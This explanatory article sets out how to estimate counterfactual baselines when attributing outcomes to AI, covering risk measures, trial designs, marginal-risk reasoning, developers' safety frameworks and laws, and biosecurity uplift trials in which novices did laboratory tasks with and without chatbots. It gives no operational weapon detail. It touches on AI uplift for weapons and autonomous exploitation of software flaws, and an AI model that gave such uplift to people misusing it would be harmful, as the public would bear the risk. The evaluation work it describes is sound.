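# Counterfactual baselines for attributing outcomes to AI systems

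## What is a counterfactual baseline, and why must it be estimated?

Saying that an AI system caused something, such as a faster project or a greater risk of misuse, means comparing what happened when people had the system with what would have happened if the same people had gone without it. Researchers call the second scenario the counterfactual, and it serves as the baseline when they measure AI's effect as the difference between the two. The counterfactual did not happen, so nobody can observe it and it must be estimated. How large AI's effect appears depends on that estimate.

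If a team finished a project in 40 days, the claim that AI cut its time by 20% implies that the same people would have needed 50 days without AI. Unlike the 40 days, which can be counted on a calendar, the 50 days must be estimated, so the 20% figure can be no more reliable than the reasoning behind that estimate.

A convenient baseline can differ greatly from the counterfactual one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a rise by a factor of 2.09. Using the early 2025 figure as the baseline would credit AI with the whole rise, but output might have risen for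 other reasons. The paper also compares AI users with colleagues in the same month, and its main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Dividing 44.3 by 1.46 gives a counterfactual baseline of about 30 pull requests for April 2026 without AI. This is rough, because the 1.46 comes from a model of individual developers and not from the company average. By this estimate, about 9 of the 23 extra pull requests had some other cause. Even this may understate AI's effect, because automated code review reached all developers at about the same time, and a comparison between colleagues can't measure the effect of something they all share.

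### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the two histories as a pair of potential outcomes. For a given person and task, Y(1) is the result that person would get with AI, and Y(0) is the result the same person would get without it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If a lawyer would draft a contract in six hours with AI and eight without, the effect on her time is minus two hours.

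But she drafts the contract only once. If she uses AI, we can record the six hours she takes but not the eight she would have taken without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. We cannot observe both values for the same unit, so we cannot observe the effect on that unit. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because one of the two values is also missing for each additional lawyer.

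Having a lawyer draft the same contract twice, once with AI and once without, would not reliably show the AI's effect. Holland uses a light switch to show when repetition works. A person who flicks the switch and watches the lamp is willing to believe that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because the lamp behaves the same way at any hour and is unaffected by earlier flicks. Holland calls these two assumptions temporal stability and causal transience. They are less plausible for the lawyer, who would know the contract after drafting it once and would finish the second draft faster with or without AI.

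Holland's statistical way round the problem gives up on the individual and asks about a population. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in it. Since the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means,

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the population. The step looks trivial, but it changes what a researcher needs. Some people can supply the average with AI and others the average without it, and no one has to supply both.

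An average effect does not show who gained. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, imagine 20 patients for whom both outcomes are known. Ten would die with a heart transplant and ten without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would save six of the patients and kill six others. A trial alone cannot detect this, although *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that combining trials with observational data can recover some information about individuals.

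Both outcomes also need more precise definitions than "with AI" and "without AI". Hernán and Robins remark that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until somebody states the dose and the schedule. The equivalent details for AI are the model, the tools around it and the time people have to use it. The notation also assumes that one person's result does not depend on whether other people get the treatment. An AI user who passes tips to a colleague breaks that assumption. The colleague then has no single Y(0), because their result without AI depends on which people nearby have it.

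### Risk difference and risk ratio

Suppose 100 people attempt a difficult laboratory task, and 10 would succeed without AI while 15 would succeed with it. The risk difference is 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 15% / 10% = 1.5. The names come from medicine, where the outcome is often death or illness, but "risk" here means the share of people who have the outcome, whether good or bad.

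Neither figure identifies the people whom AI affected. AI may help five people and hinder nobody, or it may mislead all ten who would have succeeded alone and help fifteen others succeed. Both possibilities, and every case between them, fit the same totals.

The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating the number of cases. A difference of five percentage points means one additional success for every 20 people who get access, or 5,000 for every 100,000. The ratio describes how strongly AI multiplies a chance, and it can sound alarming or impressive even when the chance is tiny. Hernán and Robins describe a treatment that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. The ratio is 3, but the difference is 0.000002. A risk assessor who knows only that AI triples the chance of a rare event cannot tell how many events to expect.

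The risk ratio can be the same in different groups while the risk difference varies widely. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use data on a blood pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. The treatment prevented one stroke for every 13 people who took it in the group with a starting risk of about 2 in 10, but only one for every 167 in the group with a starting risk of 15 in 1,000. In these data, the ratio would be more useful for predicting the effect on a third group. But Colnet and colleagues argue that in general the risk difference carries over to new populations more easily, because it requires adjustment for fewer of the ways in which the populations differ.

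The ratio is also undefined if nobody succeeds without AI, which can happen when the task is hard and the group is small. Its value depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In the laboratory example, AI multiplies the success rate by 1.5 but the failure rate by 0.94, since 85 people fail instead of 90. Giving both underlying rates, 10% and 15%, lets readers work out whichever figure they need.

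A real study would not have both numbers for the same 100 people. It might compare two groups of 100, whose results could also differ by chance. If 10 people succeed in one group and 15 in the other, the usual 95% interval for the risk difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points, which includes both no effect and a modest harm.

### Four ways to fill in the missing outcome

The cheapest estimate compares people who use AI with people who do not. Holland shows what goes wrong. If AI has the same effect on everyone, then

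observed gap = effect of AI + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0)).

The term in brackets is the gap that would exist even if nobody had AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers before they adopted AI. Simply comparing the two groups would have counted that head start as an effect of AI. Each of the main methods removes or avoids the bracketed term, and each rests on an assumption that the data cannot fully check.

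*Randomisation.* A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people at random to get the AI or not, and uses the results of the control group, who don't get it, in place of the missing Y(0). This assumes that the groups are otherwise alike on average and that the control group does not use the AI. Trials can also randomise cases instead of people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an algorithm's risk assessments in such a trial and found that they did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate.

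*Parallel change in a comparison group.* When AI use was not randomly assigned, researchers can use difference-in-differences. They measure how an outcome changed among adopters over a period, then subtract the change among people or firms that did not adopt AI, or adopted it later. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applies this method to 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. The method allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that without AI they would have changed by the same amount.

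If AI reached everyone at once, the only comparison left may be with the past. Trend extrapolation extends the pre-AI trend and treats the gap between it and the observed values as AI's effect, assuming that the trend would have stayed stable without AI. That assumption may not hold for US productivity growth. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour.

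*Calibrated judgement.* Researchers can also ask people who know the work what would have happened, either informally or through the structured questioning known as expert elicitation. Wu (2026), in *AI should earn its keep*, describes a commercial guarantee that relies on such judgements. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, estimates the agent's output with a tool it checked against engineers' own assessments of how long the work would have taken them. This approach assumes that people's judgements are right on average, which they may not be. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* recounts a trial by the research group METR in which developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

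### Control condition and baseline

Even a perfect estimate of Y(0) applies only to the comparison made in the study. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and "no AI" rarely describes the alternative fully. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of human uplift, the change in people's performance caused by access to AI. One expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete and other aids before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. People in a control group always have some technology, so the result measures the effect of AI relative to that technology.

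Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish a control condition from a baseline. A control condition is the comparison within a study that identifies the causal effect. A baseline is the reference point used afterwards to judge how large the effect is, or to compare it across studies and over time. Suppose the 10 successes in the laboratory example came from people with ordinary internet search. Search is then the control condition, and the uplift is five points. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a new model may care more about what it adds to models already on sale. If an earlier trial found an uplift of four points for last year's model, the new one adds about one point over that baseline. Both figures can describe the same trial's result, and a reader who doesn't know which baseline was used can easily mistake one for the other.

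The subtraction also requires the two trials to have used similar tasks and similar people. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can rarely rerun an old trial on a new model, since they would have to recruit new participants. Later participants have also had more practice with AI. A baseline that moves forward every year can hide gradual increases, which one of the experts called a "boiling frog" problem. If each year's model adds one point to the last, no single release looks alarming, but the total after ten years is ten points.

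Inconsistent use of the word "uplift" makes the confusion worse. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that leading organisations define it in incompatible ways. Some mean any gain in human performance, others mean help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also suggests a gain, though uplift can be negative, as it was for the developers in METR's study.

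### Construct, internal and external validity

Researchers ask three separate questions about whether a study supports the claim that people draw from it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a study's treatment, comparison and measurements match the ideas in the claim. "AI makes programmers more productive" is a claim about useful software, but code is easier to count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on research in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software releases. Chen and Stratton likewise found that gains in coding did not fully carry over to software output, and for AI agents they traced the loss to a bottleneck in code review. A real effect on code therefore may not support a claim about useful software. Paskov and colleagues also treat a badly chosen control condition as a problem of construct validity. If the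 comparison does not represent the relevant alternative, the study does not support the claim, even with flawless randomisation.

Internal validity concerns whether AI caused the observed difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group with "internet only" may receive some of the treatment (a form of contamination). The treatment can also change, as when one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw nominally the same model begin to refuse more requests after an update. An update that reaches only some participants makes the comparison between groups less reliable. If it reaches all of them alike, the comparison may still be valid, but the study then measures a changing product.

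External validity is the extent to which a sound result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Another of those experts used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who study misuse have a harder problem, since they cannot recruit malicious actors. At the company with the doubling target, developers had AI tools without seat or token limits, so He and colleagues suggest reading their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

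Kelly and colleagues add statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are strong enough to support any conclusion. The interval from −4 to +14 points would fail that test. More participants would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve the other problems, and fixing one of those can make another worse. For example, a trial that runs for months in a real workplace resembles ordinary use, but it gives the control group time to find AI elsewhere. A two-hour laboratory task keeps the control group from using AI, but it resembles very little that people do at work.

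## Compared with what: no AI, the internet or last year's model?

In the laboratory example, 15% of people succeed with the internet and the new AI model, and 10% with the internet alone. Suppose also that 14% succeed with the internet and last year's model, and 2% with no tools at all. The new model's uplift can then be correctly reported as 13 percentage points over no tools, 5 over the internet alone, or 1 over the internet and last year's model.

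| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 13 points | 7.5 |
| Internet alone | 10% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Internet and last year's model | 14% | 1 point | 1.07 |

The 13 points are the effect of the internet and the model together, and the internet alone accounts for eight of them. An examiner deciding whether candidates may bring laptops could use this figure, but it greatly overstates the effect of AI. A model of this quality adds five points in a world that already has search engines, and a legislature needs that figure when deciding whether to regulate such models as a class. The one point is relevant only to deciding whether to release the new model while last year's stays available.

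The baseline for a decision should contain whatever people could still use if the decision went the other way. If last year's model runs only on its developer's servers, a regulator could order both models off the market, which would save five points. But if the developer has published that model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, nobody can recall those copies, and blocking the new model would save one point at most.

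### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought this reasoning into the debate about models with published weights. People had warned that such models could help with weapons, fraud or disinformation, often without checking how much a search engine already helped. The paper proposed judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

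Their framework has six steps. An analyst first describes who would misuse the model, how and against whom. The analyst then establishes how large the risk is without the model and how well existing defences contain it. The last three steps are to look for evidence of how much risk the model adds, assess how easily people could defend against that added risk, and set out the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

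Accounting for defences can greatly change the estimate of what a model adds. In the laboratory example, the model raises the share of people who can do the laboratory work by five points. If checks by DNA suppliers would stop four out of five of these extra people from getting materials, the model raises the share who complete an attempt by only one point. A trial that measures only laboratory success cannot show this difference.

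Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish marginal risk. In their own two worked examples, open models seemed to add little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but open image generators clearly added to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Such findings can go out of date quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

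### The boiling frog, worked through

The small gains behind the "boiling frog" problem can also compound. Suppose last year's model gives a 14% success rate and each of the next ten releases multiplies that rate by 1.07. The first release raises it to 15%, and the tenth raises it from 25.7% to 27.5%. Together, the ten releases multiply the rate by 1.97, nearly doubling it. A rule against any release that adds more than two percentage points would have allowed all ten, while a fixed ceiling of 25% would have blocked the ninth.

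Trials would be unlikely to detect the effect of a single release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 15% at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 19,000 people in each group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. At that scale, each trial would probably find no significant difference from the previous model, whether or not the models differed. Detecting the combined effect of all ten releases would take only about 140 people per group.

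A regulator could compare each model with its predecessor and multiply the ratios, but the errors would accumulate. With ten such trials of 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval for the combined ratio would run from about 1.1 to 3.5, even if every estimate happened to be exactly right. A single trial of the starting model against the tenth release, also with 1,000 people per group, would give an interval from about 1.6 to 2.4 with a tenth of the participants. The single trial would require somebody to have kept a working copy of the starting model, and Paskov and colleagues list versioned snapshots of models among the solutions that experts proposed.

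Developers compare new models both with earlier ones and with a set threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in chemical and biological tests the model "differed only modestly" from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also judged the model against a set threshold, the ability to substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. It concluded that Opus 5.5 fell short of this threshold, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. A set threshold helps developers notice when small changes between models add up to a large one. If a developer reasoned only that each new model was close to one that had passed, the tenth in the series could pass because of a test last run on the first.

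### Should the baseline move?

The best reason to let the baseline move is that blocking a new model removes only what that model adds. If four of the five points are already available to everyone and will stay so, blocking the model does not remove them. A fixed baseline would treat a model that adds almost nothing the same as the first model that added a lot, and could even keep a safer product from replacing a more dangerous one. But a determined attacker will use whichever model helps most, so a safer model reduces that attacker's options only if the older one is no longer available.

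A baseline fixed at a past date also has a measurement problem, because other tools improve too. Suppose the internet of 2021 would have given an 8% success rate and today's internet without AI gives 10%. Measured against 2021, the new model's uplift appears to be seven percentage points, but two of them come from better websites, databases and videos. Researchers cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group either, because search engines now have AI built in.

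However, the people who have to deal with the consequences must plan for the total risk. A health agency preparing for attacks has to plan for a success rate of 27.5%, and the 1.8 points that the latest release added are of little use to it. With a moving baseline, a dangerous model's contribution also becomes part of the baseline once the model is permanently available, and isn't counted against any later release. A developer could therefore make its next model look less risky simply by releasing this one.

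Defenders of the moving baseline can reasonably reply that a release decision shouldn't assign blame for earlier ones. But someone still has to track the total effect of all releases, and a rule that uses only the moving baseline doesn't assign that job to anyone. Another complaint about fixed baselines is that eventually every new model will cross the threshold, which then no longer separates one model from another. This is easier to answer, because the threshold can still trigger safeguards that every later model must keep, and a rule can add a second, higher threshold measured from the same starting point.

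### What the rules compare with

The main company frameworks and laws do not share a baseline, and some of them use several.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company's models need safeguards against severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the risk passes five tests, one of which is being "net new". A risk is net new if people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The framework's example of existing tools is those available as of 2021, which puts the comparison before ChatGPT. But the test also refers to whether the outcome can "currently" be achieved, so it is unclear how to treat a non-AI tool that appeared in 2024.

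The framework's biological threshold is clearer. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The reference year for AI that speeds up AI research is 2024. The cybersecurity thresholds have no reference year and mostly describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in hardened systems without human intervention. Evaluators can test such thresholds without a control group, but the results don't show how much the model adds to what attackers could already do.

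In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats that pass all five tests. The "net new" test could exclude a serious danger that people could already cause in 2021. The test's wording on scale, actor and cost partly answers this objection, because an old kind of attack counts as new if AI makes it much cheaper or enables people who could not have carried it out before.

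OpenAI has said that it is replacing the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company decided the text, which dates mostly from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds to Astra on 1 September. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer practices as still in progress.

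Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date for one of its thresholds. A model meets the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, Anthropic's therefore includes early chatbots, so the same model could show a smaller uplift under Anthropic's rule. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but specifies no comparison. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

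The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. "Additional" implies a baseline, but the threshold itself does not specify one, so whoever designs the test has to choose it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, likewise describes weapons risk in relative terms. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could do. It also lets a provider skip some testing, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with acceptable risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but risk could gradually rise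 if small increases counted as "similar" and the reference model kept changing.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, sets an unusually precise baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". (Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.) The baseline expands as new websites and textbooks appear, but it never includes what other foundation models provide. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion for dangerous information just because a rival's chatbot also gives it. In the laboratory example, the law's baseline would give a result much closer to the five points than to the one.

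Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit on uplift, and both rely heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both sets of rules and notes that this document overlaps in places with its Preparedness Framework. A company's own choice of baseline can therefore end up in the document it gives regulators.

### When a rival has already released

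A developer that holds its models to a fixed standard may find that a competitor has released an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its own safeguards in that case, but it must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

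So OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide how strongly to safeguard it. The condition about staying more protective prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it barely limits OpenAI if a rival has no safeguards, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The main limit is then the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

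Google DeepMind's 2025 framework contains a looser reservation. It says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

Anthropic once committed to keeping the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

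Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with procedures for what it calls marginal risk analysis. It uses the term more narrowly than Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did. It means an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out the benefits of proceeding. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

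Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's risk reports cover both overall and marginal risk. Publishing both makes it harder to suggest that a model poses little danger just because it adds little to existing risk.

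### "Someone else would release it anyway"

Developers can also use the argument behind these clauses before any rival has acted. They can argue that if they hold back, someone else will release an equivalent model, so their own release changes nothing. This counterfactual claim needs to state how likely the other release is and when it would happen.

Suppose people attempt the laboratory task 1,000 times a year. An uplift of five percentage points over the internet then means 50 extra successes a year. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model three months later, releasing now causes about 12.5 extra successes, all in those three months. If the chance of the rival's release is only 60%, the expected number is 27.5 in the first year (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 12.5) and 20 in each later year (0.4 × 50). The prospect of a rival's release therefore reduces the harm that a developer can expect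 to cause, but the harm is zero only if the rival is certain to release a model that is at least as capable, and to do so no later.

The calculation also assumes that the rival's plans do not depend on the first release, but they often will. A company may release its own model sooner, or drop a safeguard, because a competitor moved first. The first release is then partly responsible for the second, and its true effect could exceed 50. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety, which assumes that companies react to one another like this. The person predicting the rival's behaviour usually works for a company that wants to release, which is another reason to ask for evidence. OpenAI's clause is stricter than the general argument because it requires a confirmed release by another company, not just a forecast.

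Suppose three developers each have an equivalent model ready, and each is correctly certain that the other two will release theirs. Each calculates that its own release adds nothing, and all three go ahead. There are then 50 extra successes a year, although the three separately calculated effects add up to zero. Each calculation is correct, because holding back alone would change nothing, but if all three held back there would be no extra successes. A government with authority over all three should therefore use 50 a year as the combined effect of the releases.

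Courts have faced a similar problem when two separately started fires merged and destroyed a house that either would have burnt down alone, and they have generally been unwilling to let both fire-setters escape liability. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total by averaging what each party adds over every possible order of acting. Whichever of the three developers releases first adds 50 successes a year and the others add nothing, so each is credited with a third, or about 17. This divides responsibility but does not predict what would happen if one developer withdrew.

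The word "unavoidably" is therefore important in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis, because one developer acting alone may be unable to avoid the risks from other companies' models even if all the developers together could. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction and delay its own models until it does. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Promises like these could make joint restraint possible, since each company would hold back only if the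 others did. But a single competitor that couldn't make a strong argument would release Anthropic from the first promise, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply.

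## How much does AI help novices in biosecurity trials?

OpenAI's biological threshold depends on how much a model helps novices beyond what they could do without AI. The most direct way to measure this is to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, but the earliest exercises made no such comparison. In 2023, students without scientific training on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots supplied relevant information. However, no similar class spent the hour using a search engine instead, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added.

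Two studies in early 2024 included a control group. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with one of two language models as well. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above them. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies graded written work, so they did not test whether participants could carry it out in a laboratory.

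### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. Half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI.

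The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but they could not ask anyone for help. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

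Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed. The five tasks represented skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
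|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team had registered in advance. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a P value of 0.759. The P value is high because the team tested only for an advantage from AI, and the internet group did slightly better.

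Among all 153 participants, no single task showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. The cell task came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group succeeded at this task more often (80% vs. 63%, P = 0.025). That result deserves less weight, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, with fewer attempts.

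Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because the same people appear in all of them and someone who stops early in a task also misses its later steps. If chance had put a few more of the abler people in the AI group, that group would probably have led on most steps even if AI had no effect. In a statistical model that treated each person's furthest step as one result, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

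### How a null result and a positive estimate can both be right

The main result is a risk difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −9 to +6. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Nine successes in total are too few to distinguish a moderate benefit from a moderate harm, so the result does not show that AI had no effect.

To get more information from the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the 765 results from all five tasks, about 280 of them successes, in one model. The model treats the tasks as related examples of laboratory work, so results on each one affect the estimates for the others. It also allows for some participants being better at every task. For a new task of the same general kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if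 the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The model's estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

Across all five tasks, the AI group succeeded 39% of the time and the internet group 34%, a ratio of 1.15, which is lower than 1.42. But most of those successes came from the easy tasks, where the ratio can't be very high. If 78% of people succeed without AI, the ratio would be only 1.28 even if everyone succeeded with AI. The 1.42 is also the average of a skewed range of possible values, and the largest values raise it.

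The main outcome and the pooled estimate also depend on different people. If success in one core task had been unrelated to success in the others, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figures were several times higher, partly because nobody could attempt the virus task before succeeding with cells, and probably also because the most able people did well throughout. The main outcome therefore reflects a few strong participants in each group. The observed pattern could have arisen because AI did little for them but helped weaker participants get further, or it could be due to chance.

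The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than its precision suggests, because the team decided on it after seeing how few people had finished. It supports the modest claim that mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat with individual laboratory tasks. If the internet group's 6.6% is the baseline, the estimate's upper limit of 2.62 times that rate is about 17%, so a much larger effect is unlikely. But that increase would still mean about one additional success for every ten people with access, which a regulator might consider substantial.

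### Why rare successes need large trials

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of a depends on how strict the significance test is, and b on the power wanted. For the usual two-sided 5% test and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

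Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. Dividing the bracket by the squared difference gives 55, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 430 people per group. The Active Site trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other.

The planned sample of 75 people per group was reasonable given the predictions made before the trial. The team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters also expected a large gain. With those rates, a one-sided test and 90% power, the formula gives 72 people per group. That is far fewer than a 5-point difference would require, because the expected difference was 21.6 points and the formula divides by the square of the difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded,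 about a third of the expected rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that at this lower rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, a tool can make people considerably better at it without many more of them succeeding. Statisticians call this a floor effect. An easy task is no better, because people who succeed without AI can't show that it would have helped them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. This works well if AI helps a reasonable share of people finish. If no one succeeded without AI and 5% did with it, about 150 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. But if AI gets people only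 part of the way, everyone in both groups will be recorded as having failed.

Measuring partial progress, as the Active Site trial did with its 22 steps, helps with this problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues would go further and let people start each stage even if they had failed the one before. This would show where AI helps, but not how many people could complete the whole sequence unaided.

More participants would also help, but they would raise the cost. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million. The actual cost might be much lower, since he describes most of the costs as fixed.

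### A ten-person pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three in the internet group and four in the AI group. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for two of those three and three of those four.

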